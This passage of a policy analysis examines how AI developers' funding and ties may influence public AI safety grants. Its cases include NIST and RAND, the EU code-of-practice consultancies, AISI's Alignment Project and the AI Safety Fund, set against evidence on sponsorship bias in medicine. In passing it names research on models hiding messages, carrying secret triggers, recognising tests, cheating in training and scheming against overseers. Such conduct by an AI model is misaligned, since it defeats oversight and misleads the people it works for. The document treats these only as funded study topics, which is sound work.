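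The memo draws on *One Bad NOFO?*, a study by Dan Bateyko and Karen Levy of notices of funding opportunity (NOFOs), the documents in which US agencies invite applications. They collected more than 40,000 federal notices, examined those that mentioned AI, and found only a handful of scoring criteria or restrictions specific to AI. The finding bears only indirectly on safety research, because the memo's own examples are programmes whose recipients use AI, including a public housing grant that paid for facial recognition cameras. But reviewers work from the criteria in the notice, so if a notice doesn't specify how much access an evaluator needs, a reviewer has little formal reason to mark down a study whose access terms came from the developer.

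The memo also explains that oversight is light partly because grants are supposed to be hands-off and burdensome conditions can drive away good applicants. A funding body that demanded every email between a university and a developer would learn more about the developer's influence, but it would probably receive fewer proposals.

### The rules on conflicts of interest

The legal duty to deal with a conflict of interest depends partly on whether the government uses a grant or a contract. For US grants, the main rules are in part 200 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, known as the Uniform Guidance. It requires each agency to set a conflict-of-interest policy and recipients to disclose potential conflicts under that policy, so how much a recipient must disclose varies between agencies. It also requires a merit review for discretionary awards, those where the agency chooses the recipients.

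An executive order of August 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, added a review of discretionary awards by senior political appointees and made clear that peer reviewers only advise. An appointee might stop a bad award, but a developer with friends in the administration also has another person it can try to persuade.

US contracts come under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which has a more developed idea of organisational conflicts of interest. These arise when a company's other business could distort its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage. They usually take one of three forms:

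- **Impaired objectivity.** A firm tests a model for the government while earning money from the model's developer.
- **Biased ground rules.** A firm helps to write the specification for a contract and then competes for it.
- **Unequal access to information.** A firm learns something confidential on one government job that helps it to win another.

The official in charge of the contract must look for such conflicts early and avoid, neutralise or mitigate the significant ones before making the award. The official could mitigate a conflict by giving the sensitive part of the work to a different firm. These rules were in Subpart 9.5 of the regulation for many years, and a 2022 law called for clearer definitions and examples. In 2025 the government began rewriting the whole regulation, and agencies started applying new text through temporary "deviations" before formal rule-making. A bidder therefore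 has to check which version the agency has adopted.

In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023 requires a public buyer to prepare a conflicts assessment for a contract and keep it under review. The EU's Financial Regulation, recast in 2024, bars officials and outside assessors from acting if family ties, politics, money or another personal interest compromises their impartiality. It also requires that a company bidding for a contract have no professional interests that could harm its performance of the work.

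Officials can apply all of these rules more easily to a firm's existing contract with a developer than to its hope of winning one.

### NIST's planned awards and RAND

On 14 December 2023, about six weeks after the US AI Safety Institute was announced, three Republicans and three Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST. The signatories included the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023).

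In their letter, the House lawmakers criticized the quality of the field that NIST was about to fund. They said findings in the AI research community were often "self-referential" and received too little criticism from outside experts, and that researchers disagreed about scope and definitions. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023), they wanted to avoid paying for invalid evaluation methods or for research hidden by corporate secrecy. They asked NIST to brief their staff on how it would award the grants.

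The letter stemmed from a complaint about procedure. According to a press account, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, said NIST staff had told the committee on 2 November that the agency intended to make AI safety grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on the institute on 17 November or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December.

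The letter did not name either group. Two anonymous people told the reporter that one was RAND, a large American think tank. A footnote in the letter cited a RAND report on AI and biological risks as an example of research that had not been through academic peer review. Vaughan would not confirm that RAND was involved or identify the second group, and RAND did not answer questions about a partnership.

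RAND attracted suspicion because of its donors. In 2023 it had received more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy is a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways of doing good and has focused heavily on catastrophic risks. Critics quoted in the press account thought the movement's ties to leading AI companies suggested an attempt to hold back competitors or distract regulators from harms AI was already causing.

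This falls well short of showing that a developer steered an award. Open Philanthropy is a foundation and does not sell AI models. Its money would count as a developer's influence only if a developer had shaped the foundation's priorities, the foundation had shaped RAND's work, and NIST had chosen RAND as a result. The press account has evidence that the foundation funded RAND, but none that the money changed RAND's findings or that the other two steps happened. One of the anonymous sources worked on policy at a major technology company, which may have had its own reasons to dislike research on catastrophic risk, though the source could still have been right about the grant.

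A stronger point is that senior RAND staff had contributed extensively to President Biden's executive order on AI, which the White House used to give NIST the job of setting up the institute. If NIST had planned a contract, an official might have had to consider whether this meant RAND had helped set the contract's ground rules. But the rule on organisational conflicts does not cover grants, and US law does not require a competition for every grant. An uncompeted award could have been lawful, but outsiders would have had no rival bids or reviewers' scores to check the choice against.

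NIST spokespeople said the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made", and promised that it would act openly and maintain its scientific independence. They would not say whether NIST staff had told the committee about RAND. NIST confirmed to AIPressRoom that it had received the letter and would respond through the appropriate channels.

The dispute then faded without a public explanation of what happened to the plan. After a committee hearing in 2024, Lucas sent written questions about the institute's $50 million budget request and the timing of its vision document, and Lofgren sent others about cyber security, plastics and forensic science. Neither asked about the awards. According to the answers in NIST (2024), Congress had cut the agency's research budget by $33 million, and $12.3 million of that was to come from grants and similar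 awards, mostly ones that NIST had not yet made. So if NIST dropped the plan, it may have done so for lack of money rather than because of the committee's letter.

NIST's later purchases of evaluation work are much better documented. In August 2025, it announced agreements worth up to $3 million in total with Battelle, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science (NIST, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, 2025). NIST had published a notice of the planned purchase in April. In a separate competition, Analygence won an order worth up to $2.1 million to develop cyber evaluation tasks for frontier models, and HigherGov (2025), a database of government contracts, records that NIST received two bids.

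RAND is not among these winners, but the contracts are separate from the 2023 plan and leave its outcome unclear. They show that NIST could buy AI evaluations with public notice when it chose to. Even with public notice, a buyer that receives only two bids has little choice, and the announcement does not reveal which developers the winning firm also works for.

If Vaughan's account is right, the dispute exposed a gap in NIST's procedure, since NIST had apparently picked two recipients before telling the public that money was available. RAND's donors created an appearance of influence, but there is no proof that a developer changed any of NIST's decisions.

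### The consultancies behind the EU's code of practice

The European dispute involves developers more directly. In September 2024, the European Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft a voluntary code of practice to help providers of general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office also hired outside support for the process, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). The contract went to two consultancies, Wavestone from France and Intellera from Italy, and to the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels.

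Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies in June 2025. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about how EU institutions behave and can recommend changes, but cannot cancel a contract. Wavestone said in 2023 that it would help Microsoft introduce its generative AI assistant, Copilot, in French companies. It won a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award in 2024, the year the drafting began. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services.

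The complaint relied on the Commission's tender document, which said contractors must not have conflicting interests that could harm their performance of the contract. The campaigners argued that the Commission should therefore have rejected a consultancy with a commercial stake in the rules. This reads the clause rather broadly, because the clause covers only conflicts that could harm the work. A firm that books meeting rooms and collates comments has less opportunity to do that than one that proposes wording. Nearly every large technology consultancy also sells something connected with Microsoft, so excluding them all might leave few bidders. But Wavestone's Copilot business was close to the subject of the code, and a careful buyer would have wanted to know exactly what its staff would do.

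The Commission had denied the same groups' earlier claim that technology companies had better access to the drafting. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the complainants said they had received no answer on the conflict of interest. There is no known finding from the Ombudsman either. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* later described three open inquiries on AI. They cover the making of technical standards, outside experts' use of AI to assess funding bids, and gaps between the AI Act and the code. According to the European Ombudsman, the third inquiry, which is separate from the consultancy case, began with a complaint from a Member of the European Parliament that the code seems to exempt some developers from reporting energy use.

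An older case suggests how the European Ombudsman might approach the question. The Commission hired BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, to study how EU banking rules could take account of environmental and social goals. BlackRock's clients and investments gave it an interest in the study's findings. The Ombudsman noted that the company had improved its chances of winning the contract with an exceptionally low price, which people could see as an attempt to gain influence. A low price normally helps a bidder win, and the bidder with the most to gain from the resulting rules may also be the most willing to work at a loss.

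In November 2020, the Ombudsman concluded that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" about the conflict before awarding the contract, as reported in Agence Europe's *Commission should have been "more vigilant" in the 'BlackRock' case*. She criticised the Commission's checks but did not establish that BlackRock had written a biased study.

For the code of practice, the known facts create an appearance of influence and give good reason to suspect a procedural gap. The Commission's assessment of the bidders would show whether that gap existed. Proving that the consultancies changed the code would take further evidence, such as a draft from before they handled it, the change they proposed and a record of the experts accepting it. The campaigners claimed that large companies had weakened the rules on advanced AI, but companies could have done that through their own comments, without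 Wavestone or Intellera. Technology companies criticised earlier drafts as too restrictive.

The contract paid for help with drafting rules. The AI Office buys technical evaluations of models separately, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of that work, divided into lots for different risks. The complaint did not cover that tender, but a more serious conflict of the same kind could arise there, because the firms with the most experience of testing frontier models may have gained it by working for the developers.

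An industry can also use conflict-of-interest rules to try to remove its critics. When an anti-smoking network joined the winning consortium for an EU contract on tobacco control, an umbrella organisation of tobacco and nicotine manufacturers complained that the network's interest in preventing smoking was a conflict. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission handled concerns regarding alleged conflicts* found that the Commission had assessed the matter adequately. A developer could make the same objection to an evaluator that campaigns for stricter AI laws. The funding body would then have to decide whether strong views about a risk should count as a conflict in the same way as money from the companies that create it.

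## What happens when developers pay into the fund?

Developers supply some of the money in AISI's Alignment Project, so they are involved in the fund without having to lobby or bid for a contract. AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026, when AISI announced the first 60 awards, the total had passed £27 million. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, backed the project from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February.

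### Cash, credits and shares

The partners contribute different things. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers promised grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million of AWS cloud credits, and venture capital from private funders for companies selling alignment products. The other founding backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, British research funders and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences.

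The government quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in support of the project but gave no figure for the company's contribution. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Anthropic and AWS were supplying computing resources. The project's website now offers researchers cloud computing and API credits, which pay for using a company's model over the internet.

The type of credit could affect what a team studies. With cloud credits, a team can rent machines and run an openly available model whose inner workings it can examine. API credits usually let it send questions to a finished model and read the answers. API credits for one developer's model also give a team a reason to study that model rather than a rival's, although the study could still embarrass the company that donated the credits.

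OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), nearly half of the £12 million the fund gained between its launch and the first awards. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* mentions "additional support" from Microsoft but gives no amount. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, each would get £450,000 on average, and OpenAI's gift would pay for about 12 of them.

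### From 800 applications to 60 awards

First-stage applicants had up to 500 words to describe the problem, 500 for the planned results and timetable, and 200 for the budget, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. AISI's "research sponsors", who are experts in the field, assessed whether each bid was relevant, feasible, innovative and "actionable", and whether the team could deliver it. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told applicants that they had to pass all five criteria and that the institute would consider conflicts of interest from this stage onwards.

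The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks to improve its proposal. The sponsor could advise on the scope, methods, risks and budget, but could not sit on the panel that assessed the proposal, because AISI wanted to prevent sponsors from favouring projects they had helped to write. The panel made recommendations, and a selection board made the final decisions.

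This separation protects the last stage, but the first stage had already removed about seven bids in every eight. The panel and the board together removed only 41 of the remaining 101. A developer that wanted to keep out an inconvenient project would therefore have gained more by influencing the sponsors than by influencing the panel. AISI also gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, so a team rejected for a bad reason would probably never have found out.

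A sponsor could also make a project milder without rejecting it. Suppose a team proposed to test whether three companies' chatbots behave better when they can tell they are being tested. The sponsor might suggest using a small open model instead, either to get a cleaner experiment or to avoid annoying the companies. An investigator could find the change by comparing the first bid with the full proposal, but would need the sponsor's comments to learn the reason.

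### Did OpenAI have a say in the winners?

OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not "influence the existing process" and lets the fund support more projects that have already passed review. If that is right, the gift moved the cut-off further down the list, as the pooled money did in the earlier hypothetical fund.

However, UK AISI's rules for the same round allowed donors to do more than that. AISI told applicants that each funder in the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". It also said that only certain funders would accept bids from companies, and that projects it funded directly should last 4 to 6 months, compared with 6 to 24 months for projects in general.

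Canada's contribution shows that a donor could tie its money to particular projects. The Canadian government pledged C$1 million through CIFAR, a research organisation based in Toronto, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart for research*. Four Canadian researchers then won awards. Two of them work with Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, and will each receive C$165,000 for the first year from CIFAR's own safety programme (Amii, 2026). CIFAR (2026) counts the new awards among that programme's sixteen projects. If all four awards are the same size, the first year will use about two-thirds of Canada's pledge.

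A government can fund its own country's researchers without any bad motive. But the Alignment Project evidently did not pool all contributions, and a company could have asked for a similar arrangement.

The scoring clause covered every funder in the coalition, and OpenAI joined the coalition and helped pay for the first round. On the wording alone, OpenAI could have scored applications unless its gift agreement with AISI ruled this out.

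The dates make it less likely that OpenAI did so. AISI had planned to notify applicants between 5 and 19 November 2025. On 10 February 2026, ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German research centre, said in *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) that it had won an award from AISI's parent department. This was more than a week before the government announced OpenAI's gift. OpenAI also referred to a large pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed.

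But OpenAI and AISI could have been negotiating for months before the announcement, and a donor can still choose favourites from a list of approved projects. The assurance also comes only from OpenAI, and appears in neither the government's press release about the gift nor AISI's announcement of the awards.

The best test of whether OpenAI influenced the choice of winners would be to check whether the extra money went to the next projects in the selection board's ranking from before OpenAI made its offer. The grant agreement would show whether OpenAI had given up its right to score applications. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit helping to administer the grant, may also know of any conditions. Without such records, OpenAI's influence is plausible but unproven, and the timing is somewhat weak evidence against it.

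### The conditions that come with an award

To count as actionable, a proposal needed clear results and a plan for getting people to use them. AISI also asked applicants to consider how the research fitted "industry or regulatory needs" for developing or deploying AI safely. A study that gave regulators a reason to restrict a product could meet this criterion. A study likely to conclude that nobody should build a certain kind of system would fit less well, because the criterion is worded for systems that somebody is going to develop or deploy. There is no evidence that reviewers rejected anything on this ground.

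As in the Challenge Fund, AISI normally pays monthly in arrears. An average £450,000 project lasting a year would spend about £37,500 a month, which the recipient would have to cover until AISI reimbursed it. A university can usually manage this, but a new non-profit might need a second donor or an advance, which AISI allows only in exceptional cases. AISI permits outside funding if the applicant declares it, so a developer could support an individual project directly as well as through the coalition.

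The funding agreement is between the host organisation and "the funder(s)", who may end the funding or ask for some of it back if the project cannot be completed. A developer that signed the agreement might therefore have this power over the researchers, but one whose money passed through AISI would not.

As with the Systemic grants, recipients keep their intellectual property but give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. Developers could therefore use a new safety technique for free. This benefits them, but it is also largely the fund's purpose. Because the licence is non-exclusive, it doesn't let a donor suppress the technique or stop rivals from using it.

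The rules on publication are less reassuring. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, UK AISI replied that any restrictions would depend on the source of the money and the type of project. It advised them to check with the funder before releasing results. Some restrictions make sense, because a paper on bypassing a model's safeguards could help criminals, but a developer that could delay a paper for security reasons could also delay one that embarrassed it. The Tübingen team plans to release its results openly, so at least one project appears to be free of such limits.

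Instead of a grant, companies can receive investment in return for shares, which creates a relationship that could last much longer than the research. A start-up that makes software for monitoring AI systems would probably hope to sell it to developers, and its investors would lose money if it offended its best customers. Investors may also want to keep valuable results secret, and AISI warned applicants that projects backed by venture capital might face extra limits on commercial or sensitive information.

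AISI's rules did not specifically bar developers from applying for this investment, but none of the eight awards that AISI or the winners' institutions have described went to a developer.

### Advisers with ties to developers

Seven experts advise the Alignment Project and, according to UK AISI, "guide the direction and research focus". In February 2026 the government went further, describing the project as "led by" its advisory board. But under AISI's published procedure, the advisers have no part in choosing who gets funded, so they are more likely to influence the research agenda.

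Shafi Goldwasser of the University of California, Berkeley, Andrea Lincoln of Boston University and Marcelo Mattar of New York University appear on the list with academic posts only. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The other three have ties that matter more here:

- **Zico Kolter.** The government introduces him as head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Transformer identified him in July 2025 as a member of OpenAI's board, a position that the government left out both then and when it announced OpenAI's gift.
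- **Sydney Levine.** AISI calls her a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind, and the government calls her a research scientist there. Google DeepMind is not one of the fund's named backers.
- **Yoshua Bengio.** He is a professor at the Université de Montréal, and his non-profit, LawZero, won one of the first awards.

Bengio's organisation won money from a fund that he advises. This is the most direct conflict of interest, though it doesn't involve a developer. AISI said it would consider such conflicts, and he may have had no part in the decision, so the award creates an appearance of influence but isn't evidence of it. AISI could easily clear this up by publishing who withdrew from which discussions.

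Kolter's tie to OpenAI predates its donation by at least seven months. He could have passed on the company's views about which research was useful, or encouraged it to donate, or done neither. Few people know as much as he does about both academic research and the decisions of an AI company, which is a good reason for the government to want his advice and to mention his OpenAI role.

### What won, and what nobody asked for

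The fund set applicants two broad challenges. One was to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and the other was to design systems that do not try. CIFAR's *Fonds d’alignement Demande de propositions* (2025), the French version of the call, lists eleven priority areas:

- information theory and cryptography
- complexity theory
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods
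- learning theory
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards
- cognitive science
- interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings
- the design and evaluation of benchmarks
- methods for further training of a model and for drawing out its abilities
- experiments on monitoring AI systems and attacking their defences

Some of these areas have practical uses, though they sound remote from a chatbot. Information theory, for instance, might show when a model can hide a message in ordinary text, or when nobody could detect a secret trigger that makes it misbehave. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* discusses how to correct for the biases and limited attention of the people whose judgements are used to train models.

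Eight of the winning projects roughly match these areas, judging by descriptions from AISI, Amii, the Tübingen centre and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

| Recipient | What the project studies | Closest priority area |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | An AI system that weighs the reliability of its sources and has a second component check its hypotheses | Probabilistic methods |
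| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Rules and incentives for AI systems, including what they should remember or forget | Economic theory and game theory |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | A training method whose outcome is easier to predict | Learning theory |
| Linglong Kong | Correcting models that learn to cheat or drift from their purpose | Further training |
| Bei Jiang | Estimating rare failures that ordinary tests miss | Probabilistic methods |
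| Tübingen team | Models that can tell when they are being tested | Benchmarks and evaluation |
| Ben Van Roy | How training could produce a catastrophically dangerous model | Learning theory |
| John Duchi and colleagues | The data needed for AI systems to reflect people's honest preferences | Cognitive science or learning theory |

Some of these subjects are awkward for developers. Companies use safety tests to argue that their models are fit for release, but the Tübingen project could show that a model behaves well in tests because it recognises them. Jiang's methods could reveal failures that a company's own testing has missed. Van Roy is studying how a developer might accidentally create a catastrophic risk.

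But they are awkward for the whole industry rather than for any one company. None of the eight descriptions mentions ranking named developers by safety, checking whether a company has kept its promises, or investigating an accident at one, and no priority area is devoted to them. AISI did welcome non-technical proposals, but they had to fit its priorities.

An innocent explanation is that the fund is for inventing safety techniques, and auditing a company's promises is different work. AISI's own staff also test developers' models. But if no other public fund covered the subject, a researcher who wanted to compare companies' conduct would have nowhere to apply for public money.

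Several facts suggest that OpenAI, at least, did not write the agenda. The fund's priorities date from its launch, more than six months before OpenAI joined. In its own research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team had set out to "conduct and fund theory research", which matches the fund's strong interest in mathematics. The Alignment Project also said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

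The agenda also covers two gaps that Delaney and colleagues found in the developers' own research. One is controlling a model whose aims differ from its developer's, which is close to the first of the fund's two challenges. The other is building small examples of badly behaved AI, which the Tübingen team lists among its research areas.

OpenAI had its own reason to like this agenda. The company argues that developers are best placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers can explore theories and ideas outside the companies' plans. This division of work is reasonable, but it leaves developers in charge of many of the experiments most likely to reveal problems with their newest models. Since AISI had already chosen its priorities, though, the overlap with OpenAI's views is a better explanation of why OpenAI might want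 to donate than of why AISI chose those priorities.

Anthropic and AWS are harder to rule out as influences, because they were partners when the call came out. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* invites applicants to look for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. An applicant who did so could propose something a developer had asked for. But the lists are public, using them was optional, and one is by Google DeepMind, which is not a named backer. Drafts of the priorities from before Anthropic joined would be better evidence of any influence than the links to these lists.

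Comparing winners with priorities also cannot show what happened to the losing proposals. A subject may be missing because nobody proposed it, because the proposals were poor or because somebody blocked them. The eight projects are not a random sample of the 60 either, since AISI and the winners' institutions chose which ones to publicise.

The rejected bids would help to separate these explanations. About 7.5 per cent of all applications succeeded. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten applications proposed to compare named developers. If each had the average chance, the probability that none won would be about 46 per cent, so the lack of any such project among the winners would mean little. With 40 such proposals, the probability would be only about 4 per cent. That would justify a closer look but would not prove bias, because those 40 might have been weaker than the rest.

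### The second round

In February 2026 both AISI and the government said that a second round would open that summer. But by August, UK AISI's web page *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

AISI gave no reason on the site, and nothing links the decision to a developer. AISI might have run short of money or staff, or wanted to see the first results before paying for more.

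The change removes a useful test. A second call for proposals would have been the first written after OpenAI and Microsoft joined the coalition, so anyone could have compared it with the 2025 priorities to see which subjects had been added or dropped. If AISI's next grant scheme has the same donors, its call could serve the same purpose.

### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

An earlier American programme gave its corporate donor a more limited role. In March 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine, announced a joint programme with Amazon called Fairness in Artificial Intelligence. Each planned to contribute up to $10 million over three years. NSF would select the winners through its usual peer review, without Amazon's involvement.

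Amazon had a commercial interest in the subject because it sold face recognition software that researchers had criticised for making more mistakes with women and people with darker skin.

Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, criticised the arrangement in a May 2019 *Nature* article, *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*. He argued that NSF was lending Amazon the legitimacy of a public process at a very low price. He valued the programme at $7.6 million, or about 0.03 per cent of what Amazon had spent on research and development in 2018. He thought this weakened public research as a counterweight to industry-funded research, and he wanted governments to fund independent work themselves.

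NSF's defence was that Amazon did not choose the projects. This answers the charge that Amazon could reward its friends, but not Benkler's other worry, that companies would frame the questions. Even completely independent peer reviewers have to work within a programme that a company helped to create. The word "fairness" could favour research on making an algorithm's errors more equal over research on whether anyone should use the algorithm at all.

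NSF made awards in several rounds. One supported work at Carnegie Mellon University on organising ordinary users to find bias in algorithms, a method that people could use on Amazon's products. The award is evidence that the programme did not fund only research that was harmless to Amazon, but it cannot show which projects NSF would have funded if it had spent its $10 million without Amazon.

The rule against donor selection was still useful because readers could know in advance what Amazon was not allowed to do. The Alignment Project had no equally clear rule for its first round. It gave funders general permission to use their own criteria, and one funder later gave an assurance about its own gift.

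### A fund that developers run

No public body runs the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The four companies also founded the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association for AI safety. The association puts the fund at more than $10 million in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

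An outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, managed the money at first. It announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The developers' own association now runs a fund for independent research on the developers' products. The philanthropic donors may still object to a bad decision, but there is no longer a separate manager between the companies and the researchers.

The fund's awards do not obviously spare its donors from scrutiny. The Forum announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research received a grant to build monitors that detect scheming, in which AI agents secretly work against the people in charge of them. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could help someone cause large-scale harm. The calls for proposals went out in late 2024, when Meridian was still in charge, so these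 awards are a poor guide to what the Forum would fund from its own call.

SecureBio is also among the firms that NIST hired in August 2025 to develop chemical and biological evaluations. It has therefore worked for the US government while receiving money from a fund that developers finance and their association manages. Under the contracting rules on impaired objectivity, an official would have reason to ask how much SecureBio depends on that money. The grant alone does not suggest that SecureBio would produce a lenient test, especially since four competing companies and several charities share the cost. But a public body that keeps developers out of its own fund can still hire evaluators that developers support through another.

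| | Alignment Project | Fairness in AI | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | AISI | NSF | None |
| Known developer money | £5.6m from OpenAI and up to £5m in AWS credits; other amounts not itemised | Up to $10m from Amazon | Part of a fund of more than $10m |
| Who runs the selection | AISI's sponsors, a panel and a selection board | NSF, through peer review | Managed by the Meridian Institute, then by the Frontier Model Forum |
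| Donors' formal say | Funders may score applications by their own criteria | Amazon has no part in selection | The developers' association manages the fund |

After taking over, the Forum said it would spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects aimed at urgent problems in AI safety and security. Narrower briefs could give developers more control, because whoever writes a brief decides most of what the researcher can find. But the latest grants had used around half of the original fund, and earlier grants had used some of the rest, so the Forum may have had too little left for broader projects.

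## Does the payer change the result?

An evaluator such as SecureBio might reach the same findings with or without developers' money. No experiment seems to have tested this for AI safety research, but researchers have measured the effects of company money in medicine, nutrition and pollution control. The payer could change a study's findings, or which studies happen at all.

### Company money and clinical trials

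Medicine has by far the most evidence. Most clinical trial reports declare who paid for the trial, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, so researchers can sort trials by funder and compare the outcomes. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs and medical devices, covering more than 8,000 trials in total.

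The review gives its main results as risk ratios, which compare how often something happened in company-sponsored studies with how often it happened in the rest. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| The overall conclusion favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
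| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| The conclusion agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence for this as moderate, and the quality of the evidence on studies' conclusions as low. The figure for harms is almost useless because its confidence interval includes large effects in both directions.

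Company-sponsored studies were about as good as other studies at randomly assigning patients to treatments, following them up and reporting all the planned outcomes. They were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. A funding body that checked only these methods would therefore have missed the difference.

One possible explanation is that companies choose easier comparisons. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be honest and well run without showing whether a competitor's drug works better. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues more generally that a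 sponsor can affect the result through the framing of the question, the conduct of the study or incomplete reporting, even if the methods meet high standards.

Another, more innocent explanation is that a company may pay for a large trial only after earlier research has suggested that its drug works, which would make its trials more likely to succeed. But this would not explain why the conclusions of company-sponsored studies matched their own results less often. That finding comes from only six papers, but it suggests that some authors described their results too generously.

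A smaller sample of nutrition research showed a larger difference. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of 206 papers on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times as high when the drink's manufacturer paid for the study as when industry paid nothing. Odds ratios look more dramatic than risk ratios. If half of the independent papers were favourable, four times the odds would mean that 80 per cent of the manufacturer-funded papers were favourable, and eight times the odds would mean 89 per cent.

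The sample also included 35 studies that tested the effect of giving people a drink or changing what they consumed. Industry alone paid for 16 of these, and none had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. If funding had no connection with the results, the chance of all seven unfavourable results falling among those 19 studies would be about 0.7 per cent. But manufacturers might have chosen to fund questions likely to have favourable answers, so this does not prove that anyone softened a finding.

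The pattern is less consistent in surgery. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts 11 earlier studies of whether sponsorship is linked to positive results. Five found a significant link and six did not. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically.

None of this research assigned sponsors to trials at random, so it cannot separate the effect of a company's money from the effect of its choice of what to fund. For a public funding body, the choice may matter more than the money.

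### Which questions companies pay for

In 2018, Alice Fabbri and colleagues published a scoping review, a broad survey of existing research, on how companies influence research agendas. The review covered industries including tobacco, drugs, food, mining, chemicals and alcohol (announced in the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed*, 2018).

The review found 36 relevant articles, which used three kinds of evidence:

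- Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor. They showed that industry tended to favour products, processes and activities that it could sell.
- Seven used internal company documents, which revealed strategies for reshaping whole fields by funding topics that supported the industry's legal and policy positions.
- Ten used surveys or interviews. The researchers who took part generally knew that sponsorship could influence their priorities.

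The company documents are the best evidence of capture, because they can establish intent. A difference in topics could suggest capture where there is none, since it could also arise because a company funds research that it can use. Interviews may miss capture that did happen. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that researchers may not notice outside influences on their own agenda. It also reports that some earlier studies of universities found that work with industry had skewed academic research towards private needs, while others found no significant effect.

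Food research shows how a sponsor could benefit from funding worthwhile studies. Fabbri and colleagues examined projects sponsored by the food industry and found that 40 per cent concerned physical activity and 10 per cent highly processed food. Exercise affects health, so a public funder might have paid for many of the same projects. But if most of the money goes on exercise, the public will learn less about the food.

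*Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017), however, looked at nutrition cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, and found no significant difference in topics between industry-funded studies and the rest. Few of the studies disclosed food industry sponsorship, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Alternatively, sponsors may have less influence over cohort studies, which often collect data on many topics at once.

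Evidence on the alcohol industry is even weaker. *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a systematic review of researchers' views, quotes several who thought the industry funded only certain kinds of questions and neglected important ones. The review notes that these are opinions rather than measurements.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

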